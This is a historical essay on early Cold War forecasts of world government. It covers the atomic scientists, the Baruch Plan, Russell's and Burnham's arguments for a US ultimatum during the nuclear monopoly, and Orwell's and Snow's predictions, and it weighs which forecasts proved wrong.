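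The physicists reached their largest audience with *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback of essays by Einstein, Szilard, Urey, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others. *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), which the book's original sponsor, the Federation of American Scientists, wrote to introduce a new edition, puts its sales at a hundred thousand copies. The retrospective praises the contributors' predictions about technology. Louis Ridenour foresaw cruise missiles and the difficulty of missile defence, and Urey correctly expected the bomb to spread fear and secrecy. The political essays were less accurate. None of the contributors foresaw the division of the world between two superpowers, and they imagined something closer to the shifting alliances before 1914. They also expected deterrence to be much weaker than it apparently was.

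Much like Wells in *Anticipations*, the physicists predicted technology well and the behavior of states poorly. They had less excuse in one way, because clear signs of trouble between Washington and Moscow had already appeared by 1946.

### Hutchins's committee and Adler's five hundred years

Soon after Hutchins's broadcast, three University of Chicago professors argued to him that a university which had led the way in atomic research should now do the same for world institutions. By November 1945 he had set up the Committee to Frame a World Constitution. One of the three professors was the philosopher Mortimer Adler, who had already published a forecast.

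In *How to Think About War and Peace* (1944), Adler had argued that real peace exists only inside a state with laws, courts and police, so world peace requires a world state. In his view, leagues and alliances could produce only truces. Time's review of the book, *Blue Sky View*, reported that he expected the world state to take "some 500 years". The reviewer compared this to consoling a tired fifteenth-century harvester with the news that someone might invent a mechanical reaper in the twentieth century.

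Adler's actions suggest that Hiroshima changed his timetable, since a person who expects to wait until about 2444 for world government has little reason to help draft a constitution in 1946. But his later account contains no revised figure. Adler's *In Twenty-Five Years* (2008), the text of a lecture he gave in 1974, repeats the forecast of world government within five hundred years and says that he had also argued it was inevitable. He describes being optimistic between 1945 and 1955, but says only that he saw no reason why world peace could not be established. It was Hutchins who demanded a world society now instead of in five hundred years, and he hoped that fear might bring it about.

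In late 1946 Adler discussed world government on the radio with two colleagues from the committee, the Italian-born writer G. A. Borgese and Rexford Tugwell, a former adviser to Roosevelt. In the part reprinted as *The Making of World Government* (The Great Ideas Online, 2023), Tugwell said that for anyone with imagination the ticking of the bomb was "as loud as doom itself". In another reprinted part (The Great Ideas Online, 2022), he argued that people were now so afraid that a world government of limited powers would be impractical, because it would not promise enough security. Most federalists instead wanted to limit the government's powers so that states would find it easier to join.

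Hutchins's committee published its draft in 1948. As Time described it, voters would elect one delegate for each million people to a federal convention, which would choose a chief executive and a legislative council. Under that rule, the Soviet Union would have had less than a tenth of the delegates, and the United States even fewer.

One of the statements closest to a short-range forecast came from outside these groups, though it was about what was possible rather than what would happen. In the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine of March 1948, a speaker called full world government completely unrealistic but thought a limited one "entirely feasible" within the next few years, provided the United States took the lead.

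| Who and when | What they claimed | Deadline | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adler, 1944 | A world state will come | About 500 years | Prediction, still open |
| Hutchins, August 1945 | Fear of the bomb may bring a world society | Now | Hope and appeal |
| Einstein, 1945 and 1947 | World government will come by agreement or by conquest | None | Prediction, still open |
| Einstein's open letter, October 1947 | The United Nations should become a world government | None | Appeal |
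| Szilard, January 1947 | One chance in ten of avoiding catastrophe | One or two generations for a world government | Prediction with odds, wrong about catastrophe |
| Urey and the Emergency Committee, 1946 | Only international control can prevent ruin | None | Warning and appeal |
| Dartmouth speaker, March 1948 | Limited world government is feasible | The next few years | Claim about what was possible |

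The atomic scientists all reasoned that fear would be enough to make states agree, and they were wrong. But none of them said flatly that a world government would exist by a date that has now passed, so they are weaker examples of failed prophecy than their reputation suggests.

### Why it seemed near

People had better grounds for thinking world government possible in 1947 than at any time since. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* recounts that Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in October 1945 in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World". The next month Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the House of Commons that he favoured a world assembly elected directly by the world's peoples. The French constitution of 1946 and the Italian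 constitution of 1948 allowed limits on sovereignty in the interest of peace.

In August 1947 Gallup asked Americans whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including their own. Fifty-six percent said yes and 30 percent said no.

The United World Federalists, which formed in February 1947 when several smaller groups merged, had about 47,000 members in some 720 chapters by 1949. About twenty state legislatures passed motions supporting world federation. In June 1949 supporters in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution stating that a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy should be to develop the United Nations into a world federation with limited powers to prevent aggression. The resolution eventually had 111 sponsors, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and a group of senators introduced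 a matching one.

The polls and resolutions showed real support for world government, but they did not show that states would consent to one. People gave up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and Gallup did not ask whether they would obey a world government that ordered American troops home or sided with the Soviet Union. The resolutions would have stated an aim without binding anyone, and Congress adopted neither. Above all, nearly all of this support was in the West, and world government by consent also needed the Soviet Union's consent. Nobody could poll Soviet citizens, and their opinion would not have decided the matter anyway. In a Chicago radio script of November 1947, Holles reported a Gallup finding that 62 percent of Americans wanted their government to keep trying for an understanding with the Soviets. This is consistent with the poll on world government, and suggests that many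 of the 56 percent were picturing an agreement with Moscow that was not on offer.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once negotiated over giving the bomb to a common authority. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, with Oppenheimer as the main scientific influence, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work worldwide, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. The advisers thought inspectors could not reliably police national plants doing legal work almost identical to bomb-making. If the authority alone were allowed to do such work, any national plant doing it would be a violation in itself and much easier to spot.

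The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Three parts of it mattered to the Soviet Union.

- **Inspection.** The authority's staff would have free access to every country to survey raw materials and look for secret plants.
- **Stages.** Control would come into force step by step. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system was working.
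- **The veto.** No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the agreement.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls afterwards. He refused to give up the veto.

Each side's proposal required the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's stages, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign inspectors, and reveal what it had and where, while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would destroy its bombs without any means of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. The prospect of losing the veto made the problem worse, because a majority could then authorise war against the Soviet Union, which had few friends in the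 United Nations at that time. When the commission voted on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, ten members were in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which illustrates why the Soviets feared being outvoted. The plan still needed Soviet agreement, which never came, and the talks continued until 1948 without result.

The plan fell well short of a world government. States would have kept their armies, navies and air forces, and the authority would have made law only about atomic energy. Einstein nevertheless thought Gromyko had rejected the plan because he understood its central point, that national sovereignty is incompatible with the atomic age. Einstein also partly blamed the United States, because it had refused to promise not to use the bomb first unless others accepted its terms.

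Einstein thought nobody could know whether a more generous offer would have worked until the United States had made one. Such an offer would probably have failed, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb, and he was never likely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around the Soviet Union. Szilard also found a difficulty that goodwill would not have removed. The authority's plants would have to stand on some country's territory, and the host government could seize them in a crisis. States would therefore go on counting which side had more plants, as they had counted battleships.

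### The collapse of the movement

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. By the physicists' argument, fear should then have made both great powers consent to world government, since both could now expect to suffer atomic attack. Instead, President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The Korean War began in June, and Americans under a United Nations flag were soon fighting Chinese troops. It became very hard to argue for sharing a government with the enemy.

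Advocating world government also became risky. Anti-communists accused federalists of disloyalty, and several state legislatures withdrew their motions of support. The United World Federalists lost members quickly. Their first president, Cord Meyer, left for the Central Intelligence Agency in 1951, and the Emergency Committee dissolved the same year. By 1950 Einstein was asking for much less. He wrote in *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950) that even if nations only declared that they would work together towards a "restricted world government", this would considerably reduce the danger of war.

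The nuclear threat kept growing. Hydrogen bombs were hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945, and by the early 1960s the two superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons between them. Public fear of nuclear war rose sharply more than once in the following decades and produced large campaigns for test bans and disarmament, but never again a mass movement for world government. If fear had been all that was missing, support for world government should have grown with the danger.

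### Niebuhr, Morgenthau and the federalists' reply

Niebuhr explained the failure while it was happening, in his April 1949 article "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that people cannot create a government simply by agreeing to a constitution, and that a government can do only a little to unite people who are not already a community. Police and courts can deal with a few lawbreakers because most people obey without being forced, out of shared habits, loyalties and ideas of justice. The world as a whole mostly lacked these.

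In response to the argument from fear, he wrote that many peoples had united because they feared a common enemy, but none had formed a community because they feared each other. The bomb was not a common enemy, because Americans who feared atomic war feared the Soviet Union, and the Soviets feared the Americans.

Morgenthau thought a world state necessary but unattainable, for similar reasons. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he applied three tests that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had proposed for any form of government: people must be willing to accept it, do what is necessary to keep it standing, and do what it asks of them. He thought the peoples of the world failed all three, because they would follow their own nation in a conflict with a world state. He also pointed out that government does not guarantee peace. Of 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, he counted 78 as civil wars. A world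 state without a world community might turn international wars into civil ones, and Einstein had conceded much the same risk by proposing to forbid members to leave.

Hutchins reasonably replied that institutions help create the communities they depend on. The federalists' favourite example was the American constitution of 1787, which thirteen quarrelsome states adopted before most of their citizens thought of themselves chiefly as Americans. Supporters of limited world government added that a body dealing only with weapons would need far less loyalty than one that taxed people and ran their schools. They also argued against waiting for a world community to grow, because that might take centuries and they believed war would come much sooner.

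I think the reply works against Niebuhr's general claim but not against his application of it. Communities and governments often grow together. But the thirteen states had a common language, similar laws and a recent war against the same enemy, and they still fought a civil war within a lifetime. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost none of these ties in 1947. I also doubt that weapons are a narrow subject needing little loyalty, because a state that gives up its weapons has to trust the new authority with everything else it values.

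Szilard had already built his plan around the need to change people's loyalties. Einstein wrote in 1947 that the cause of world government could hardly succeed without the force of a religion, and by 1950 he was saying that peaceful cooperation depends first on mutual trust and only second on courts and police.

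## The argument that one power would impose world government while it alone had the bomb

World government by consent needed a trust that Washington and Moscow did not have. A few writers thought the threat of force could take its place during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. (Bostrom later compared a lead in AI with this monopoly.)

### How an ultimatum could work

The argument depends on one power alone having a weapon that decides wars. While its monopoly lasts, that power can offer each rival a choice between union and defeat. Once a rival has the weapon too, it can strike back, and the threat no longer works. The holder therefore has to act before then. It also has to use the rival's surrender to stop anyone else from making the weapon, or the monopoly will end anyway.

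Much depends on whether the rival believes the threat. Suppose Soviet leaders rated the harm of defeat at 100 and the harm of joining a world government on American terms at 60. The expected harm of refusing would be 100 times the chance of an American attack, so Soviet leaders should give way only if they put that chance above 60%. They would also know that every month of delay brought their own bomb closer.

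Harold Nicolson, a British writer and former diplomat, based a novel on this argument in the early 1930s, but he had given it up by the time he wrote *Marginal Comment*, a 1947 magazine column. He now thought that fear causes wars as well as greed, and that the bomb made everyone more afraid. He also saw that a peaceful country would have scruples about using the bomb, and that other countries would know this. Such a country, the kind that people might trust with a monopoly on the bomb, would therefore be unlikely to attack.

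### Russell's statements from 1945 to 1948

Bertrand Russell was writing about the bomb for a Glasgow weekly three days after Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) he called for an international authority that would own every atomic bomb and control all uranium, but he thought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it. He considered it less desirable, but still better than the ruin of civilised life, for the Americans to use their "temporary superiority" to make every country disarm unless it joined them in a close military alliance. He thought this might take one or two short wars, which the Americans would win. He feared, correctly, that respect for international justice would stop Washington from trying.

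Russell soon moved towards recommending this course. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) traces the change through his letters, articles and speeches. On 1 September 1945 Russell told a friend that only an American war against Russia within two years, leading to a world empire, could save the world, and that he would not dream of advocating it. Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a world confederation that the Soviet Union would have time to consider joining. If it refused and persuasion failed, he thought war would be justified, provided that the war was winnable without complete exhaustion, that the world government was democratic, and that the war would lead to a system with fewer wars. He put it more bluntly elsewhere in the article, saying he would rather see the United States conquer the world than see several independent great powers continue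 (quoted in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short*, Trainer, 2005).

In November 1945 Bertrand Russell was fairly hopeful about the Soviet response. He told the House of Lords that the Russians would see the case for international control if someone put it to them convincingly. After they rejected the Baruch Plan, he relied more on threats. He had supported appeasing Hitler before the war, and by 1946 he regarded this as a mistake that the West should not repeat with Stalin.

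In late 1947 Einstein asked Bertrand Russell to soften an article on the subject. Russell (1947) refused in a letter of 24 November, writing that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia.

Nine days later he addressed the Royal Empire Society in London. According to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, a news agency report, he called a ban on making atomic weapons futile and said that only a world government could prevent an atomic war. Nicolson, who was in the audience, recorded Russell as saying that the great powers would veto world government by consent, and that compulsion was undesirable because it meant a third world war. That left a federation of the nations that wanted peace, but it would tell the others to join or face war, and so would still rely on compulsion. The proposal shocked some of the liberals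 in the room. Russell told them he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, and the West acted soon, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government.

The communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 made Russell more pessimistic. In March he still recommended the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. In April he listed six possible futures. Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* sets them out with the likelihood Russell gave each. He thought a lasting division of the world into two zones was unlikely and a Russian return to capitalism even less likely, and he wrote that he expected a war. Instead, the division lasted four decades, and Russia then returned to capitalism.

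In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. His public statements that summer were milder. In June he called a Soviet refusal of inspection "all too likely", but advised the West only to strengthen its defences. In September he wrote that world government was unlikely to come about except by force, but that people should still try to avoid war.

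His best-known statement came at Westminster School in London that November, in reply to a question. If Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, he saw three possibilities: war before it had atomic bombs, which the West would win fairly quickly; war after it had them, which the West would win at a terrible cost; or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the two wars seemed clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war. He denied it, pointing out that he had urged the West to be ready to use force if necessary.

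### Did Russell advocate war?

Perkins concludes that Russell never called for an unconditional attack. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly argued that the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and that it probably would accept. He recommended the ultimatum while clearly expecting it to fail only in the letter to Marseille.

Blitz does not think this amounts to advocating war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty because he wants a confession, not an execution. Perkins replied that he didn't mind what anyone called the policy, as long as they understood that under it the West ought to fight if the Soviet Union refused.

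Perkins has the stronger argument. The police officer can drop the threat if it fails, whereas Russell thought the West should carry out its threat. He told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In April 1948 he ranked an early war ending in American victory second only to a peaceful division of the world. His letter to Einstein also suggests that he was less confident the Soviets would comply than he told the Royal Empire Society.

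Russell's contradictory accounts made the dispute worse. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", and in 1959 he said it was entirely true that he had advocated one. Many on the left had already decided against him. Bone reports in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* that the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his views as incompatible with being its president.

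His claim that the Soviet Union would give way to an ultimatum was never tested, because nobody issued one. His expectation of war in April 1948 was wrong.

### James Burnham's two empires

James Burnham, a philosophy professor at New York University and a former follower of Trotsky, made the case in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He reasoned that if two powers had atomic bombs, each would fear a surprise attack and have a motive to strike first. He thought it foolish to expect fear of retaliation to keep the peace. He believed that only an absolute monopoly on the bomb would be safe, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to hold one.

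He shared the ideal of world government by consent but considered it impossible in the time available. Much like Niebuhr, he reasoned that separate states had united voluntarily only when they shared a culture and faced an outside enemy. He concluded that the only real alternatives were a communist world federation and an American-led one, which he was willing to call an empire.

Burnham had a fairly loose empire in mind. He asked readers to imagine that New York and Pennsylvania had bullied and bribed the other American colonies into a union, and had kept control of its army and foreign policy. The empire's one essential task would be to keep atomic weapons from everyone else. Burnham thought the United States should begin by offering Britain and its dominions common citizenship and full political union. It should win over other countries with loans, goods and respect for their customs,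 while letting everyone know that it would use sanctions or bombs if it had to. The empire would count as a world government if the Americans could enforce their decisions on every state, as Burnham's phrase "decisive world control" seems to imply.

In *The Managerial Revolution*, written in 1940, James Burnham had expected a few super-states to divide the world, with none able to conquer the rest. The bomb changed his mind, but George Orwell kept to a version of that older forecast after 1945.

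Burnham expected the United States to vacillate between toughness and appeasement rather than build this empire. He thought full-scale war might be four or five years away or, much less likely, ten, and that a vacillating United States would probably lose it, even if the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs when it began. The first American attack would be a huge victory, but the communists would abandon their cities and fight on through guerrilla warfare, strikes and sabotage until the Americans gave up.

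This last prediction weakens his case for the monopoly, because if bombing alone could not make the communists surrender, the bomb was much less decisive than he claimed elsewhere in the book. Burnham was right that the United States would not follow his policy, but wrong about the war, deterrence, and there being only two alternatives.

### What the monopoly could not do

Burnham wrote, "Who controls the atom will control the world." The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) shows that the United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly.

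| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Total power in megatons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers: 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. Each is the midpoint, rounded up, between the department's figures for that year and the next (its figure for 1950 was 299). They are probably end-of-December estimates based on mid-year counts, so the two series do not really conflict.

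Even these bombs were not ready to use. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of them was assembled. A crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. Only aeroplanes could deliver the bombs, and the first type, the B-29, carried one at a time (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Until the end of 1948 only about thirty B-29s had the necessary modifications, all in one group in New Mexico. They could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so they would have needed bases in places such as Britain. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his account no crew completed the mission as planned.

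The Soviet army was the other obstacle. Western intelligence estimated that it had 175 divisions, many of them within reach of western Europe, while the Americans had one infantry division and a lightly armed constabulary in Germany. *Europe's Fate in New War*, a newspaper report of a lecture in Amsterdam in October 1947, describes Russell's warning that if war came after Russia had a store of bombs, its troops would occupy the western part of the continent. They could probably have done so without any bombs. An American ultimatum would therefore have put Paris and Brussels at risk as well as Moscow.

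In May 1949 a committee under the American air force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs, ten times the 1947 stockpile, on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East.

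Even winning the war would not have been enough to create a world government. The United States would have had to keep inspectors, and soldiers to protect them, across the Soviet Union, which covered a sixth of the world's land. Germany had invaded it with more than three million troops in 1941 and failed to hold even the western part.

### What the United States chose not to do

America imposed some of these limits on itself. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to 3 million a year later and 1.6 million in mid-1947. Soldiers overseas demonstrated to go home, and Congress backed them. Burnham complained that members of Congress were putting votes ahead of the national interest. The Soviet Union demobilised too, but it kept the larger army. According to figures Nikita Khrushchev gave in 1960, its forces fell from more than 11 million to about 2.9 million by 1948.

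The United States could also have built bombs faster. It made 11 in 1946 and 1947 combined, and 166 in the next two years. Part of the increase came from better designs, tested in the spring of 1948, and part from the higher priority the government gave the work as relations with Moscow got worse.

Above all, the United States never issued the ultimatum. The Baruch Plan contained no threat of war against a country that refused to join. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry atomic bombs.

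Military planners prepared for atomic war. Perkins cites two secret plans, Broiler and Trojan, as preparations for surprise attacks on the Soviet Union, but most historians describe them as plans for responding to a Soviet invasion. Under either reading, the plans don't show that a president decided to start a war, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

NSC 68, a government strategy paper of April 1950 that Blitz quotes, gives the best official statement of the reasons. It said that most Americans found preventive war unacceptable and that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It added that many people, above all in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order after a victory. Russell and Burnham wanted the threat of war to lead to such an order. A world government that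 began with an unprovoked atomic attack would have had few willing subjects, so its rulers would have needed even more soldiers.

### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test, because American scientists were still confirming the evidence of the explosion.

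An ultimatum works only before the rival has the weapon, and the Americans did not know when the Soviet Union would get it. In early 1949, an official who trusted the estimates would have seen little reason to hurry, since the stockpile was growing quickly and the Soviet Union seemed to be about four years from a bomb. But the United States did not have the 133 bombs in Harmon's plan until the first half of 1949, a few months at most before the Soviet test, and even 133 would not have been enough to make the Soviet Union surrender.

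Historians still disagree about how much each of these causes mattered. *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), by the political scientist George Quester, examines why the United States did not exploit its advantage. A larger stockpile might have led to an ultimatum if weakness was the main reason, but it would have made little difference if the main reason was moral reluctance. Marc Trachtenberg has shown that American officials took preventive war more seriously than people later assumed, particularly in the years just after the monopoly ended. This suggests that reluctance was not universal, though it was strong enough among top leaders to prevail.

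Soviet strength is also in dispute. In 1982 Matthew Evangelista argued that many of the 175 divisions were far below full strength, that much of the army's transport was still horse-drawn, and that it probably could not have overrun western Europe. If he is right, the Americans had more freedom to threaten than they believed, but they had to decide based on the intelligence they had, which was an estimate of 175 divisions.

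It is harder to know how Stalin would have answered an ultimatum. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks the American monopoly made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he was afraid of looking weak, but probably also made him more careful about using force. His conduct over Berlin fits this. He cut off the roads and railways to a city that a nuclear power was defending, but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949 without giving up any territory. Disarming and accepting a foreign authority would have been a far larger concession, so Russell's private doubts of late 1947 were probably nearer the truth than his public confidence.

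## Forecasts of world government or ruin, and the outcome they left out

Russell spent much of the late 1940s urging the West to threaten the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb made that policy hopeless, but he went on forecasting world government. In his essay "The Future of Mankind" (*Unpopular Essays*, 1950), he wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would come before the end of the century: extinction, barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

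Russell had published the same list in German in 1948, in the first issue of the magazine *Der Monat*. He did not claim to know which of the three was most likely, only that the existing system of separately armed states could not continue. That system still existed at the end of 2000, when eight states had nuclear weapons and no authority stood above them.

### An argument by elimination

Russell's list becomes a forecast of world government for anyone who also expects mankind to avoid disaster:

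1. By 2000 there will be extinction, barbarism or a world government.
2. There will be neither extinction nor barbarism.
3. Therefore there will be a world government.

The third statement follows logically from the first two, but the conclusion depends on the list being complete. The second statement came true and the third did not, so the list must have been incomplete. It left out a world of many armed states that deter one another because each knows that an attack would bring unacceptable damage in return.

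Leaving this outcome out was a very strong claim. A forecaster in 1950 who gave armed coexistence only a 5% chance of lasting fifty years would have had to give it about a 6% chance of ending each year, whether in ruin or in union (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). Russell offered no such estimate. He relied on the general belief that sovereign states would sooner or later fight, and assumed they would do so before 2000.

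Russell's proviso about the unforeseeable does not excuse his forecast. UnHerd asks whether it was unforeseeable in 1950 that people would muddle through, and it clearly was not. The American strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces was now to prevent wars instead of winning them. In April 1948, Russell himself had included a lasting division of the world into two zones among six possible futures, though he thought it unlikely.

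Others who thought this way also knew about deterrence but expected it to fail. In July 1955 a group of Nobel laureates meeting on the German island of Mainau accepted that fear of nuclear weapons was keeping the peace for the time being, but thought it a delusion to expect that fear to prevent war in the long run. In a manifesto published the same month, Russell, Einstein and nine other scientists asked whether mankind would renounce war or put an end to itself.

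### Snow's certainty

The English novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, gave a much shorter deadline. In "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", an address to American scientists in December 1960, he said the great powers had two choices. They could restrict nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests, and accept some risk that the other side would cheat. Otherwise, he considered it certain that the arms race would speed up, that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and that some of the bombs would go off within ten.

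Snow predicted nuclear war within ten years only if the great powers failed to restrict their arms, a condition that some later accounts leave out. It is fairest to count the forecast as a miss, although an admirer of Snow could say that the 1963 test ban was the agreement he had asked for. The treaty banned all tests except those underground, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after it than before, their combined arsenals kept growing, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The arms race went on much as Snow had feared, yet nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between his forecast and the end of 1970.

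### Russell drops the deadline

In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) still thought that a society with modern science could not last long unless a single authority held all the major weapons. But he set no date for either disaster or world government, and he now accepted that such a society might survive without that authority for ten years, or even a hundred, through stopgap measures and luck.

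Russell's main new argument was that a war could start by accident. American radar stations had mistaken flights of wild birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and commanders had recalled bombers that had already set off. He thought such a mistake was unlikely to start a war in any given month, but that over years of cold war the chance would grow until it was "almost a certainty".

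Russell had also changed his mind about how a world government could come about. He thought conquest had been possible until both sides had the hydrogen bomb, which he described as roughly a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb, but now neither side could win. He could barely imagine a neutral China ruling what was left after a war between the two alliances, if the wind blew the right way. He thought it much more likely that civilised life would end in the neutral countries too.

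That left voluntary agreement, for which Russell sketched a constitution. About nine regional federations would send members to a world legislature in proportion to their populations. Every large military unit would mix nationalities, and the senior commanders would come mainly from small countries that could not hope to rule the world. He said the sketch was "emphatically not a prophecy". He also admitted, much as Niebuhr had argued in 1949, that a world government would have no outside enemy to hold its people together, but he hoped education could make up for this.

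For the next few years, however, Russell wanted East and West to declare that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, avoid provoking each other for two years, and set up a committee with equal numbers from the West, the East and neutral countries. The committee's proposals, taken together, should give neither side a net gain. Armed coexistence was the outcome his 1950 list had left out, and by 1961 he was proposing ways to make it safer.

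Russell's *The Last Essay*, a manuscript he marked "1967", did not mention world government. He still thought it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate the human race, but the alternative was now "conciliation" between the great powers. He wrote that if peace lasted another ten years "it will be possible to hope". Peace did last, and the great powers stayed sovereign.

### Orwell's stalemate

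Within three months of Hiroshima, George Orwell described the missing outcome, in which two or three "monstrous super-states" would divide the world between them. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, he argued that expensive weapons concentrate power, whereas cheap and simple ones, such as the rifle, let small nations and ordinary people resist. He expected the bomb to concentrate power because only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of making one.

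Orwell thought these states would most likely agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another, though they might still threaten people who could not retaliate. Since the states could not conquer one another, large wars would probably end, but this would leave a "peace that is no peace". He took his map of three empires from Burnham's earlier book, and noted that the third, an East Asia under China, did not exist yet. On the same day, The Spectator (1945) took the more usual view that only giving up war altogether could ensure that nobody would use the bomb, and that if this was impossible humanity would not last long.

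Orwell returned to the subject in 1947 in *Future of Socialism*, a series in the American magazine *Partisan Review*. He listed three possibilities. The United States might attack while it alone had the bomb, or several countries might acquire bombs and then destroy one another's industrial centres. The third, which he thought the worst, was that fear would stop everyone from using the bomb. Two or three super-states, with a near-divine caste at the top and slaves at the bottom, would then crush liberty more completely than ever before and might last unchanged for thousands of years.

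His list was better than Russell's because it included what happened. The Soviet Union got the bomb within a few years, as he expected, and the two strongest powers then remained rivals for four decades without fighting each other directly.

He was mostly wrong about life inside and around the super-states. He thought the bomb might rob subject peoples of all power to revolt, but dozens of colonies became independent over the next thirty years, and guerrillas wore down the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. His own rule about weapons helps explain this, since rifles were still cheap and the bomb was of little use against people who fought with them. The western countries also remained democracies and traded heavily with the rest of the world. China was too poor to be a third superpower in the twentieth century, though it looks much more like one now. The Los Angeles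 Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a war between the great powers.

### Why deterrence needed no government

Deterrence depends on being able to hit back after an attack. In the early 1950s this was doubtful, because a surprise attack might have destroyed most of a country's bombers on the ground, so each side had a reason to strike first. From about 1960 both superpowers increasingly put their weapons on submarines and in underground silos. An attacker could no longer expect to destroy them all, and the remaining weapons would be enough to ruin the attacker's own country. Russell quotes a 1958 estimate by the American defence secretary that a nuclear war between the two alliances would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in western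 Europe.

With losses on that scale, even an unreliable threat of retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose a government would gain 100 by destroying its rival without being hit back, and lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated. An attack is worth making only if the chance of retaliation is below one in eleven, or about 9%. An ultimatum like the one Russell had wanted must be far more believable than a deterrent threat, because it demands that the rival give something up, not just that it refrain from attacking.

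Deterrence also did not need the trust that world government had lacked, because either side could build submarines on its own. In a March 1955 speech, the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, defended Britain's decision to make a hydrogen bomb by arguing that it would deter attack. *Living with the Bomb*, a New Zealand commentary on the speech, reports that he thought a major war "most unlikely" for three or four years, because until then only the United States could deliver a full-scale hydrogen-bomb attack at a few hours' notice. After that, he expected mutual fear to keep the peace.

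Some historians and political scientists doubt that deterrence prevented a third world war. John Mueller argued in 1988 that the great powers would have avoided one even without nuclear weapons, because they remembered the second and were broadly content with its result. Either way, Russell's list of possible outcomes was incomplete.

### Agreements between rivals

In 1961 Russell named four urgent tasks and complained that governments had achieved nothing on any of them. Governments have since made some progress on all four.

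| Task | What governments agreed | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping nuclear tests | A ban in 1963 on tests in the air, in space and under water; a ban on all tests in 1996 | The 1996 treaty is still not in force |
| Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Nine states have them |
| Nuclear disarmament | Limits on American and Soviet missiles from 1972, and cuts from 1987 | About 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986 |
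| Ending instant retaliation | A direct line between Washington and Moscow from 1963 | The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes |

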